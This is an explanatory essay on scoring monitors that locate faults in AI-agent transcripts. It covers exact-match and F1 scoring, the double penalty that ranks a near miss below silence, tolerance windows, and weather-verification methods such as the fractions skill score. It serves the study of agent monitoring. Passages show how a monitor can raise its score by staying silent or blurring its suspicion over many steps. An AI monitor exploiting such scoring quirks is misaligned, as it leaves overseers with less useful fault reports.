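# Scoring monitors that point close to a fault but not exactly at it

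## Finding a fault in a long output and grading the answer

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that works through a task in steps, sometimes hundreds of them. It reasons, runs a command or a search, reads the result and continues. The transcript is the ordered record of those steps. When a run fails, someone has to find where it went wrong, which is slow to do by hand. A monitor is a model or program that reads the output instead and reports where the fault is.

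Monitors often come close to a fault without locating it exactly, for example by naming step 103 when the mistake is at step 100. The usual grading method gives that answer zero, the same as an answer seventy steps away, and some scores rank it below giving no answer. Weather forecasters had the same problem when rain fell a short distance from where they predicted, so they developed scores that give credit for being close. Similar scores could be used for monitors, though a generous score also rewards a monitor that flags half the transcript or guesses.

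### What a monitor reads and returns

Every monitor reads some or all of the transcript, usually along with the agent's task and sometimes the correct answer. A language-model monitor can read the whole transcript at once, go through it one step at a time and stop at the first step that looks wrong, or decide which half contains the mistake and keep halving until one step remains.

A monitor's simplest output is a single step number, but many runs contain more than one mistake worth reporting. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 transcripts with 841 annotated errors, an average of 5.68 per transcript, and a monitor tested on them must list each error's location and category. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the transcripts of research agents into spans, stretches of consecutive activity with one local aim, such as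 planning or checking a source. Its test transcripts have about twelve spans each, and the monitor returns the ones that contain errors.

A monitor can also give every step a suspicion score. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained a small network that does this and then selects the step with the highest score. The full set of scores also shows whether the step with the second-highest score was next to the selected one or far from it.

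### After the run or during it

A monitor that reviews a finished run has the whole record and usually knows that the run failed, while a monitor that watches a run as it unfolds has neither advantage. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference. At each step k, its auditor sees only the steps up to k and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names one of those steps and the agent responsible. False alarms matter a lot in this setting because continuing is usually the right verdict and some runs contain no fault. The model trained for the paper raised at least one alarm in 2.4% of fault-free runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model tested.

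Live monitoring is also hard because there may be little to see early in a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from 2,659 partial transcripts of 600 coding-agent runs if each run was already past saving. When the monitor called a run lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the task's name. Adding the task's core requirements raised that to 28.8%. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before the run starts, when a monitor can read only the agent's declared plan and permissions. The monitor can check whether the agent has more access than it needs, but it can't name a faulty step because the agent hasn't taken any steps yet.

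Locating a fault precisely is therefore mainly a question for finished runs.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

For example, a 20-step transcript might have faults at steps 4, 9, 15 and 17, while a monitor flags steps 4, 9 and 12.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | a flag on a faulty step | 2 (steps 4 and 9) |
| Miss | a faulty step without a flag | 2 (steps 15 and 17) |
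| False alarm | a flag on a sound step | 1 (step 12) |
| Precision | hits ÷ all flags | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | hits ÷ all faults | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 4/7 = 0.57 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A monitor that flagged all 20 steps would have a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.20, giving an F1 of only 0.33.

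When each run has one labelled fault and the monitor names one step, exact-match accuracy is the share of runs in which the monitor names the labelled step. If a monitor reads ten failed runs and names the right step in three, its accuracy is 0.30. Precision, recall and F1 are also 0.30, because each of the seven wrong answers counts as both a miss and a false alarm (the double penalty). These measures can differ from accuracy when a monitor is allowed to name no step. The AgentForesight auditor is allowed to do this, so Zhang and colleagues grade it by F1 on exact steps.

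### The decisive error

All these counts presuppose a label that marks the fault, and a failed run may offer many candidates. The usual choice is the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define by imagining a repair. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, leave everything before it alone, replace the action at t with a correct one, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result τₜ. The mistake is decisive if the repair turns failure into success, and where several mistakes pass the test the label goes to the earliest:

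t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Read literally, this counts too many mistakes as decisive. If every later action also becomes correct when a mistake is fixed, then fixing even a harmless early slip would come with a successful run. In practice, the labels in that work come from experts who read each run and judged which mistake made it fail. The scheme also doesn't fit every run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts runs by outcome and by whether they contain a first mistake that a judge can locate, and finds some that succeed despite one and others that fail without any single decisive mistake.

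Runs with a decisive error also contain other errors. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381, or 7.62 per run, and one in each run was the critical error. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 22 stayed in place without affecting anything. The remaining 104, about two per run, persisted to the end, so a monitor cannot rule them out as repaired or harmless.

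Many of these rivals are copies of an earlier error. An agent builds on its earlier steps, so a wrong value at step 10 can turn up again at steps 14, 20 and 31, each time looking like a new mistake. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the step that first introduces an error, the steps that inherit it and pass it on, and the steps that only expose it. The exposing step is often the easiest to notice. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model reading the raw log picks step 3, where the symptom appears. Given a graph of which steps drew on which, the same model picks step 2, where the error began.

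The gap can be much wider. In the 1,184 failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated for *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23. A monitor that flags step 23 has found a real symptom of the right fault, but 21 steps after the fault occurred.

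Results on research agents are consistent with this. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.549 on error spans overall but identified the first error in only 24.1% of transcripts. Finding roughly which parts of a run are bad is evidently much easier than finding where the errors began.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired at the end, and excludes steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error. Even with this rule, it can be hard to choose between neighbouring steps. In one of the benchmark's travel-planning runs, an agent records several lodgings in steps 73 to 77 and each time mistakes a nightly price for the total for a two-night stay. The label is step 73, but the lodging in the final plan enters at step 74. A monitor that named step 74 would have found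 the right misunderstanding in the right place, but it would get no credit under exact matching.

### Who&When and the exact-step task

Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the benchmark that made exact matching the standard, together with their definition of the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents working on real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and settled disagreements by discussion. The runs form two splits. In the algorithm-generated split, software assembled the agent team for each question, and runs have at most ten steps. In the hand-crafted split, all runs come from one system that engineers carefully designed, and they have 5 to 130 steps.

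The original experiments used GPT-4o as the monitor. Reading step by step gave the best step accuracy on both splits, with 0.255 on the algorithm-generated runs when the monitor was given the correct answer to the question, and 0.088 on the hand-crafted runs when it was not. (The 14.2% in the paper's abstract matches the average for step-by-step reading over both splits, with and without the answer.) Choosing a step at random scores 0.191 and 0.042, so the improvement over chance was small. Reading the whole transcript at once did worse than chance on the shorter, algorithm-generated runs, scoring 0.125 with the answer and 0.135 without. Later work reports higher scores. Bakish and colleagues reached 0.552 and 0.293, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, got as high as 0.524 and 0.393 by prompting recent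 models directly.

A monitor can give a wrong answer on Who&When because the logs are incomplete. They record what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), developers cannot reliably locate the fault from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 runs. Exact-match scoring treats these cases the same as careless reading, and it gives an answer one step from the fault the same score as an answer at the far end of the transcript.

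### Seven monitors and one fault

In a constructed example to illustrate what a score rewards, seven monitors read a 200-step transcript with one fault, at step 100.

| Monitor | Steps it flags | Number of flags | Steps from the fault to the nearest flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Near | 103 | 1 | 3 |
| Far | 30 | 1 | 70 |
| Silent | none | 0 | none to measure |
| Wide | 81 to 120 | 40 | 0 |
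| Scattered | 5, 15, 25 and so on to 195 | 20 | 5 |
| Last | 200 | 1 | 100 |

Exact is the most helpful to a reader who already knows that the run failed and wants to find the step that made it fail. Near should rank close behind, because a reader who opens the transcript at step 103 and looks back three steps will find the fault. Wide belongs third. Its forty flags include the fault and cut the search to a fifth of the transcript, but the reader still has to find the fault among them.

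The silent monitor neither helps the reader nor wastes their time, so it is a natural baseline. The far monitor should score below it because it sends the reader to a sound part of the run, seventy steps from the fault. The scattered monitor should also score below it. It flags every tenth step whatever the transcript contains, so its flags don't help the reader find the fault, even though one is always within five steps of it.

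Last, which always names the final step, also belongs in this group. It is a hundred steps off here, although *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that it is right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks, where agents often fail by leaving something undone.

The score should therefore rank exact first, then near, wide and silent, with far, scattered and last below them. The order among those last three is less clear. A reader who noticed that a monitor always names the last step could ignore it and lose nothing, but a single confident flag at step 30 is harder to dismiss. Ranking silent above these three also assumes that the reader knows the run failed. If nobody knew, even a badly misplaced flag might prompt someone to open the transcript.

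## The double penalty: why a near miss can score below silence

In the example with seven monitors, the near monitor receives a double penalty, one for missing the fault at step 100 and one for the false alarm at step 103. The silent monitor receives only the penalty for the miss, so it scores better.

Squared error shows the double penalty most simply. Each of the 200 steps has a true value, 1 at the fault and 0 elsewhere. The monitor gives each step a value, normally 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two values, and lower is better. The near monitor is off by 1 at step 100 and by 1 at step 103, for a total of 2.

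The table below adds an eighth monitor, spread, which divides one unit of suspicion evenly over steps 81 to 120, reporting 1/40 for each. It is off by 39/40 at the fault and by 1/40 at the other 39 steps, so its squared errors sum to (39/40)² + 39 × (1/40)² = 0.975.

| Monitor | What it reports | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 at step 100 | 0 |
| Spread | 1/40 at each of steps 81 to 120 | 0.975 |
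| Silent | 0 everywhere | 1 |
| Near | 1 at step 103 | 2 |
| Far | 1 at step 30 | 2 |
| Last | 1 at step 200 | 2 |
| Scattered | 1 at every tenth step from 5 to 195 | 21 |
| Wide | 1 at each of steps 81 to 120 | 39 |

The near and far monitors tie, although one flag is three steps from the fault and the other is seventy. Blurring a flag over many steps also improves the score. The spread monitor beats silence without singling out any step, and a monitor that had read nothing could score 0.995 by spreading its suspicion evenly over all 200 steps. The wide monitor flags the same forty steps as the spread monitor but comes last because it flags each one at full strength.

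### Finer forecasts that scored no better

Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid can represent smaller features, such as a narrow band of heavy rain. *Does increasing horizontal resolution produce more skillful forecasts?* (Mass, Ovens and colleagues, 2002) examined two years of forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, made on grids with points 36, 12 and 4 km apart. In one case study, the 4 km grid produced more realistic structures and intensities, but traditional scores didn't reflect this because the forecast had a small timing error. A timing error is the closest weather equivalent of a misplaced flag, because a transcript also runs in a single order. *Verification of temporal variations*, a study of wind forecasts, suggests that fine detail becomes a "liability" under scores that sharply penalize small errors in time or place.

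Martin Goeber and Clive Wilson of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, examine this problem in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* They consider a minimal case in which rain falls in one of two neighbouring areas. A detailed forecast that puts the right amount of rain in the wrong area has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1. A forecast of no rain scores 0.71. A forecast of half the rain in each area scores best, at 0.5, even though it gets the amount wrong in both.

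They also found that a displaced rain area beats the half-and-half forecast only if more than three quarters of it overlaps the real one. If it is displaced by its full width or more, the double penalty applies in full. A large rain area can therefore be slightly displaced and still beat the half-and-half forecast, but a flag one step away from a single-step fault gets the full penalty because it doesn't overlap the fault at all.

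Goeber and Wilson still saw a reason to prefer the displaced forecast. A model that can produce heavy rain may put it in the right place next time, whereas a model that always smooths it away will miss every heavy event. Likewise, a monitor that flags the wrong step may flag the right one next time, but one that never flags anything will miss every fault.

Elizabeth Ebert of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did much to turn this complaint into a research programme. Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, observed that detailed forecasts can look realistic and be very useful to forecasters, yet often score poorly because an exact match is hard to achieve. Skok and Pic (2026), in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, cite Ebert's 2008 work for the double penalty and write that, as a result, "not forecasting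 the event is preferred to forecasting it slightly displaced."

*Smoothing and Spatial Verification of Global Fields* (Skok and Kosovelj, 2024) lists the difficulty of telling near misses from large displacements as a drawback separate from the double penalty. It needs its own remedy, because a score that penalized every misplaced flag by 1 instead of 2 would end the double penalty but still give flags at steps 103 and 30 the same result.

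### Why blurring pays

Suppose a monitor assigns probability p to a step containing the fault. If it flags that step outright, its summed squared error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so the expected error is 2 − 2p. Silence always gives an error of 1. An outright flag therefore has a lower expected error than silence only when p is above one half.

The monitor can do better than either flagging the step or staying silent by reporting p, the probability it assigns to the fault being at that step. This gives an expected error of 1 − p². When p is 0.4, the expected error is 1.2 for flagging the step, 1 for staying silent, and 0.84 for reporting 0.4.

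Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the same result for weather. Take a quantity such as temperature, measured as a departure from its average and scaled so that its variance is 1. If the forecast has standard deviation σ and its correlation with the truth is ρ, the expected squared error is:

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The monitor's formulas apply here with ρ in place of p. A forecast with realistic variation has σ = 1 and an error of 2 − 2ρ, while a flat forecast of the average has an error of 1. The error is smallest, at 1 − ρ², when σ = ρ. Training a model to reduce squared error therefore weakens its forecasts wherever they are uncertain, and small features fade most because they are usually the hardest to predict.

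Spreading values over many steps is honest if the output is meant as probabilities. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that squared error is lowest on average when the forecast matches the mean of the true distribution. For a single step, that mean is the probability that the fault is there. But spreading is a problem when someone needs a definite answer. A map with light rain everywhere may show weather that will never occur, and a reader who sees 1/40 on each of forty steps can't tell which one to open first.

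Absolute error, which adds up the differences without squaring them, removes the reward for blurring but keeps the double penalty. *Scale-dependent verification*, by Lledó and colleagues, illustrates this penalty with a forecast that misplaces a feature and scores worse than a forecast that omits it. In the transcript example, the near monitor has an error of 2, the spread monitor 1.95 and the silent monitor 1. Under absolute error, a monitor that is less than 50% sure of every step does best by saying nothing.

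### Blurring in AI weather models

Researchers usually train AI weather models to reduce squared error on past weather, so these models show what happens when a system optimizes such a score. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts weather on a grid with points about 28 km apart. Subich and colleagues found that by day five, its forecasts had lost a quarter of the real atmosphere's energy (a measure of how strongly conditions vary) at wavelengths of about 1,250 km.

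They then retrained GraphCast with a modified score that measures the amount of variation at each scale separately from its position, so that the model could no longer improve its score by making uncertain features fainter. They estimated the new model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which it behaves realistically, at 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old figure marks where forecasts became too smooth and the new one marks where they became too noisy. The results for tropical cyclones are easier to interpret. Both versions located the storms of summer 2022 equally well, but the original made them too weak, and this error grew in longer forecasts.

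GraphCast isn't unusual. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, and all seven trained on squared error had lost energy at wavelengths below roughly 800 km by day five. Their network designs differ widely, which suggests that the training score is responsible. Blurring can also appear within hours. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), AI forecasts of cloud images were smoother at three hours than at one, with significant losses at scales below 100 km. Part of the added blur builds up because the model makes each forecast from its previous one.

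Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training score most directly in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*. They trained versions of one model that differed mainly in the training score, then evaluated their 1.5 km UK forecasts for all of 2023. The version trained on squared error produced diffuse, weak rain and underpredicted heavy rain. A version trained to preserve local detail was sharper and came closer to the observed intensities, but the squared-error version generally had a slightly lower root-mean-square error at individual locations, especially for rain.

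The sharper version generally did better on scores that compare small areas instead of single points, including the fractions skill score for rain one day ahead. Chappell and colleagues caution that some of this improvement may come from more accurate intensities or local averages, not from features that were merely out of place.

### Boundary errors in text

Language researchers encountered the double penalty in named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organizations in a text. If the text contains "Karl Smith" and a system marks "Unless Karl Smith", F1 counts both a missed name and a false one. Manning (2006) pointed out in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?* that this error earns at least two demerits, while leaving the name unmarked earns one. A system tuned to maximize F1 would therefore learn to skip names when their boundaries were moderately uncertain.

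Manning counted the errors his own system made on a standard English test set. Of 887 errors, 649 were of kinds that F1 penalizes at least twice. Only 177 of those were displacements, in which the system got the boundaries wrong. In the other 472, it marked the right words but gave them the wrong type, such as calling a place an organization.

In *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, Ortmann (2022) proposed counting each near miss as half a miss and half a false alarm. On a German test set with 6,178 names, this raised one system's F1 from 85.05 to 88.80. With this correction, a near miss lowers F1 as much as silence does. Ranking it above silence also requires partial credit, which Ortmann offers as an option.

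The method also uses overlap to match answers to names. "Unless Karl Smith" shares two words with "Karl Smith", but step 103 doesn't overlap with step 100, so a score for transcripts needs another way to match the flag to the fault.

### Exact-Step F1

Exact-Step F1, the main score for the AgentForesight auditor, counts runs instead of steps. Recall is the number of faulty runs in which the auditor names the exact step, divided by all faulty runs. Precision is the same number divided by all runs in which it raises an alarm, including sound ones. With H exact hits, U faulty runs and A alarms, the score is:

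F1 = 2H ÷ (U + A)

An alarm at the wrong step lowers recall, because the fault remains unfound, and precision, because the number of alarms goes up. Silence lowers only recall. Zhang and colleagues' test set has 163 faulty runs and 169 sound ones, and their published rates are enough to calculate what each monitor would have scored if it had stayed silent in every faulty run where it named the wrong step.

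| Monitor | Exact hits | Wrong step in a faulty run | Alarms in sound runs | Exact-Step F1 | F1 with silence in place of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 97 | 28 | 4 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 54 | 73 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 82 | 145 | 27.4 | 33.5 |

No monitor could make this change in practice, since it would have to identify which of its alarms were misplaced. But the calculation shows how much those alarms lower the score. Of AgentForesight's 28 misplaced alarms, 21 were only one step off, and staying silent would have improved its score in each of those runs.

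An extra alarm adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if it is exact, 2 to the numerator. It therefore raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being exact is more than half the current F1, or about 33% for AgentForesight. An alarm with a 30% chance of being exact and a 60% chance of being one step off would lower the expected score.

A metric has to penalize false alarms, but Exact-Step F1 penalizes an alarm one step from a real fault as much as an alarm in a run with no fault.

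Moving the deadline for an alarm by one step can change which monitor scores higher. Zhang and colleagues also tested how promptly the monitors named the exact step. When the alarm had to come by the step where the error occurred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of about 35 and AgentForesight about 32. When the alarm could come one step later, AgentForesight led by about 55 to 44.

### When the monitor must name a step

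The double penalty can push a monitor towards silence only where silence is allowed, as in live monitoring and on benchmarks such as TRAIL, where a monitor can list any number of errors and leave out uncertain ones.

On Who&When, every run has failed and the monitor must name exactly one step. Every wrong answer therefore has a squared error of 2, and counting it as 1 instead would not change how the monitors rank. The flaw in that setting is that a wrong answer gets no credit, however close it is to the fault.

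All-or-nothing credit can still lead a monitor to give a less useful answer. Suppose the monitor gives step 20 a 30% chance of being the fault and each of steps 98 to 102 a 14% chance. Exact-match scoring favours naming step 20, because naming step 100 would earn credit only 14% of the time. But naming step 100 would bring the reader within two steps of the fault 70% of the time.

### The case for exact match

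Exact match is easy to understand, and nobody has to choose how close is close enough. Partial credit usually requires arbitrary-looking constants, and Manning noted that machine-learning researchers tend to dislike scores that contain them.

A repair may also need the exact step. Suppose a system rewinds a failed run to just before the step the monitor named and lets the agent try again. If the monitor names step 103, the mistake at step 100 stays in the record, and the agent may build on it again.

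A flag close to the fault can also point to the wrong agent, because neighbouring steps can belong to different agents. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3. Gemini-3-Flash flagged step 2, where a manager agent was planning. AgentForesight flagged step 5, which was further from the fault, but correctly named the search agent.

However, an inexact answer is sometimes good enough for a repair. Zhang and colleagues rewound the 163 faulty runs to just before the step each monitor had flagged, had the flagged agent redo that step using the monitor's diagnosis, and let the system finish. This rescued 107 runs with AgentForesight, 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 with GPT-4.1. Each total is ten higher than the monitor's number of exact hits, so each monitor helped rescue at least ten runs in which it had not flagged the labelled step.

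Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the experiment has no comparison with restarting from a random step. The direction of the error probably matters too. If the mistake is at step 100, exact match gives zero to both step 97 and step 103, but restarting at step 97 gives the agent another chance to get step 100 right, while restarting at step 103 leaves the mistake in place.

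## Credit within a window: step tolerances and neighbourhood scores

The simplest way to give credit for a near miss is to count a flag as correct if it falls within k steps of the fault, before or after, where the benchmark chooses k. Tolerance accuracy at ±k is the share of runs in which the flag falls within this window.

At k = 0, tolerance accuracy is the same as exact match. In the constructed transcript, where the fault is at step 100, the near monitor's flag at step 103 gets no credit at k = 2 and full credit at k = 3. The far monitor's flag at step 30 gets no credit until k reaches 70. The window is symmetrical, so flags at steps 97 and 103 get the same credit.

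Benchmarks use different values of k. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy at ±1 for SIRCA and count a missing answer as wrong. Zhu and colleagues report every tolerance from 1 to 5 for StepFinder, and *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy over a range of tolerances.

A tolerance of one step can change how methods compare. On the algorithm-generated runs of Who&When, SIRCA identified the exact step in 44.4% of runs. Its closest rival, at about 32.5%, was CHIEF, a method that turns the log into a causal graph. With a tolerance of ±1 step, SIRCA rose to 56.9%, and its closest rival became a model that read the whole transcript at once, at about 54%. The older methods gained 22.4 percentage points on average from the tolerance, while SIRCA gained 12.4.

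Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older methods often find the right part of the run but pick a neighbouring step that passes on or reveals the error instead of the step that introduced it. That is plausible, but these runs have at most ten steps, so a three-step window covers much of the transcript and some of the gain is probably luck. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, the older methods gained only 6.8 points and SIRCA 4.6.

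### LongRCA Bench

Long runs leave more room for both near and distant misses. LongRCA Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. They come from travel planning (685 runs), web tasks (177), software repair (128), service tasks (108) and work in a computer terminal (42). The errors arose in ordinary use. In the median run, 48 steps follow the labelled fault.

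Zhang and colleagues tested six methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three are familiar strategies for reading the run: all at once, step by step and by repeated halving. ECHO analyses the run at several levels of detail and takes a vote, and FALAT traces which decisions, tool outputs and messages depend on which. RCTA, the paper's own method, summarizes the run in segments and retrieves the original text of suspicious steps. It then checks whether the error was already present in earlier instructions.

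| Method | Exact step (%) | Within five steps (%) | Gain (points) | Mean error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 | 13.3 | 38.6 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 | 11.5 | 50.4 |
| All at once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 12.3 | 55.9 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 52.3 |
| Repeated halving | 3.4 | 13.3 | 9.9 | 61.7 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 66.6 |

The six methods rank in the same order at both tolerances, and each scores about 10 to 13 points higher at the wider one. The tolerance matters more for how the weaker methods look. FALAT, for example, seems almost useless under exact match but comes within five steps in one run out of eight. Even so, most wrong answers aren't near misses. RCTA fails to come within five steps in 62.6% of runs.

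The methods rank slightly differently by mean error, which excludes invalid answers. Reading all at once lands within five steps of the fault more often than reading step by step, but its mean error is larger because its bad misses are farther off.

The ranking of methods is also less stable in other tests. On a 200-run subset with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, RCTA had the best exact-step accuracy, at 13.5% against 10.0% for ECHO. When answers within five steps of the fault counted as correct, ECHO led with 26.5% against 25.0%. On Who&When, RCTA was best at finding the exact step, but reading the whole run at once was best within five steps.

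### One tolerance for runs of different lengths

The median run is 10 steps long in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA. A window of ±5 spans eleven steps, about 8% of the median LongRCA run. In Who&When it can cover a whole run, so a monitor could earn credit without reading anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat exact accuracy as their main measure and the ±5 figure as a supplement.

The effect also appears within LongRCA. Widening the tolerance from exact match to ±5 steps raised RCTA's accuracy by 22.2 points on service tasks, where runs average 55 steps, but by only 8.6 points on software repair, where they average 287. Terminal tasks are an exception, with a gain of 19.0 points on runs averaging 272 steps, although there are only 42 of them.

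A tolerance set as a fixed number of steps reflects the reader's work better than one set as a share of the run's length, as long as the benchmark reports short and long runs separately. A reader who has to search around a flag reads individual steps, and a 5% tolerance on a 700-step run covers 35 steps in each direction.

Steps also vary in size. In the travel-planning run where an agent misread nightly prices as two-night totals, steps 73 to 77 are five tool calls that one agent made in a single turn. In another system, five steps could include the work of several agents.

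### Ebert's framework

Weather forecasters also had to decide how close was close enough. Ebert notes that they read a detailed rain map as showing rain "in this area" at "about this time", because they may know from experience that the model usually places rain within 40 to 70 km of where it falls and times it to within one or two hours.

Ebert's framework formalises this habit. It moves a window across the map and, at each position, scores the forecast against the observations. It repeats this with window sizes from a single grid square to about the whole map, and with different thresholds for how much rain counts as an event. The resulting table of scores shows the scales and intensities at which the forecast is accurate enough to use.

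Many existing scores fit this framework, and each defines a good forecast differently. Upscaling, the most familiar, averages the rain in each window before comparing forecast and observation, so a good forecast is one with the right average. For a transcript, upscaling would average the monitor's suspicion scores over neighbouring steps. The windows should overlap, because fixed blocks of 20 steps would separate steps 100 and 103 but group steps 81 and 100.

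The multi-event contingency table, which Ebert credits to Atger, has a looser criterion. A forecast is good if it predicts at least one event close to an observed event. For each grid square, if the forecast has an event anywhere in the surrounding window, the method counts a hit when an event occurred in that square and a false alarm when none did.

Ebert pairs this table with the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant, which is the share of events that were hits minus the share of non-events that were false alarms. The 200-step transcript has one faulty step and 199 sound ones. With a window of 21 steps, the near monitor's flag at step 103 counts as a hit for the faulty step, 100, and as a false alarm for 20 sound steps, so the monitor scores 1 − 20/199 = 0.90. The silent monitor scores 0, and the far monitor scores −21/199 = −0.11.

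That is the right order for these three, and the window removes the double penalty. But the exact monitor also scores 0.90, because all flags within the window count equally. Only smaller windows separate it from the near monitor. At five steps, the exact monitor scores 0.98 and the near monitor scores −0.03.

### Windows against windows, or against a point

The contingency table compares a window of forecasts with a single observed point. Ebert calls this "user oriented", since many users want to know how accurate the forecast is at a particular place. Tolerance accuracy works the same way, checking for a flag near the one labelled step.

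Upscaling compares a window of forecasts with a window of observations. Ebert calls this "model oriented" because it judges a model only at the scales it is meant to represent. It is less demanding, but it suits inexact observations, such as transcript labels, where annotators may disagree about the faulty step. In the travel-planning run, comparing windows makes the score depend less on whether the annotator chose step 73 or step 74.

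The best window size also depends on the score. Ebert tested forecasts of daily rainfall across Australia on 42 days. For rain above 5 mm, the contingency table gave the most useful results with windows about 100 km across. A score that compared the whole range of forecast amounts in a window with the observed amount worked best at about 200 km. The contingency table needs a smaller window because finding one event nearby is easier than getting the distribution of rain right.

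### The fractions skill score

The fractions skill score (FSS) compares each forecast window with the matching observed window. Roberts and Lean (2008) introduced it in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* to find the scales at which a detailed rain forecast becomes skilful.

They first choose a rain threshold and mark each square on both maps 1 if its rain exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They can instead use a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of squares on each map, which removes any difference in the total area of rain and leaves only differences in position.

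Next, they centre an n × n window on every square of the map and calculate the fraction of squares in it that have a value of 1. O is the observed fraction at a given position, and M is the model's fraction. In their illustration, the forecast is wrong at the central square, but each map has six rainy squares in the 5 × 5 window around it. O and M are both 6/25, so the forecast counts as correct at that scale.

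The error at window length n is the mean squared difference between the fractions, taken over all N positions:

MSE(n) = (1/N) Σ (O − M)²

This number depends heavily on how common rain is, so Roberts and Lean divide it by a reference:

MSE_ref(n) = (1/N) (Σ O² + Σ M²)

FSS(n) = 1 − MSE(n) ÷ MSE_ref(n)

Expanding the square shows why they chose this reference. Since (O − M)² = O² + M² − 2OM, and fractions are never negative, the error can't exceed the reference. It equals the reference only when no window contains both observed and forecast rain. Substituting the expansion into the score gives a shorter form:

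FSS(n) = 2 Σ OM ÷ (Σ O² + Σ M²)

The score is 1 when the fractions match everywhere and 0 when they never overlap.

Skill scores usually compare a forecast with an independent one, such as the long-term average. Antonio (2026) points out in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* that the FSS reference is unusual because it includes the forecast being graded. As a result, predicting too much rain can raise the score.

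Antonio also shows that the FSS reduces the double penalty without removing it. Unless forecast and observations are perfectly correlated, a forecast can still score better if its fractions vary less from place to place than the observed ones. The effect is smaller than in a similar score with an independent reference, particularly for small windows and forecasts only weakly correlated with the observations.

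Roberts and Lean used the FSS to revisit whether finer models are better. They ran the Met Office model with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km for ten days of summer storms. The 1 km model was the most skilful at every scale above roughly 10 to 15 km, and it improved most on heavy, localized rain. It reached acceptable skill at scales of 40 to 70 km, 10 to 20 km smaller than the 12 km model needed. The 4 km model was little better than the 12 km one.

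### One fault and one flag

A transcript has one dimension, so the window becomes a run of n consecutive steps, with n odd so that there is a middle step. Suppose a transcript has one fault and one flag, D steps apart and both far from its ends.

The fault lies inside exactly n windows, and in each of them it makes up 1/n of the steps. The sum of O² is therefore n × (1/n²) = 1/n, and the sum of M² is the same. If D is less than n, then n − D windows contain both the fault and the flag, so the sum of OM is (n − D)/n². Putting these into the short form gives:

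FSS(n) = 2(n − D)/n² ÷ (2/n) = 1 − D/n

If n is no larger than D, no window contains both and the score is 0.

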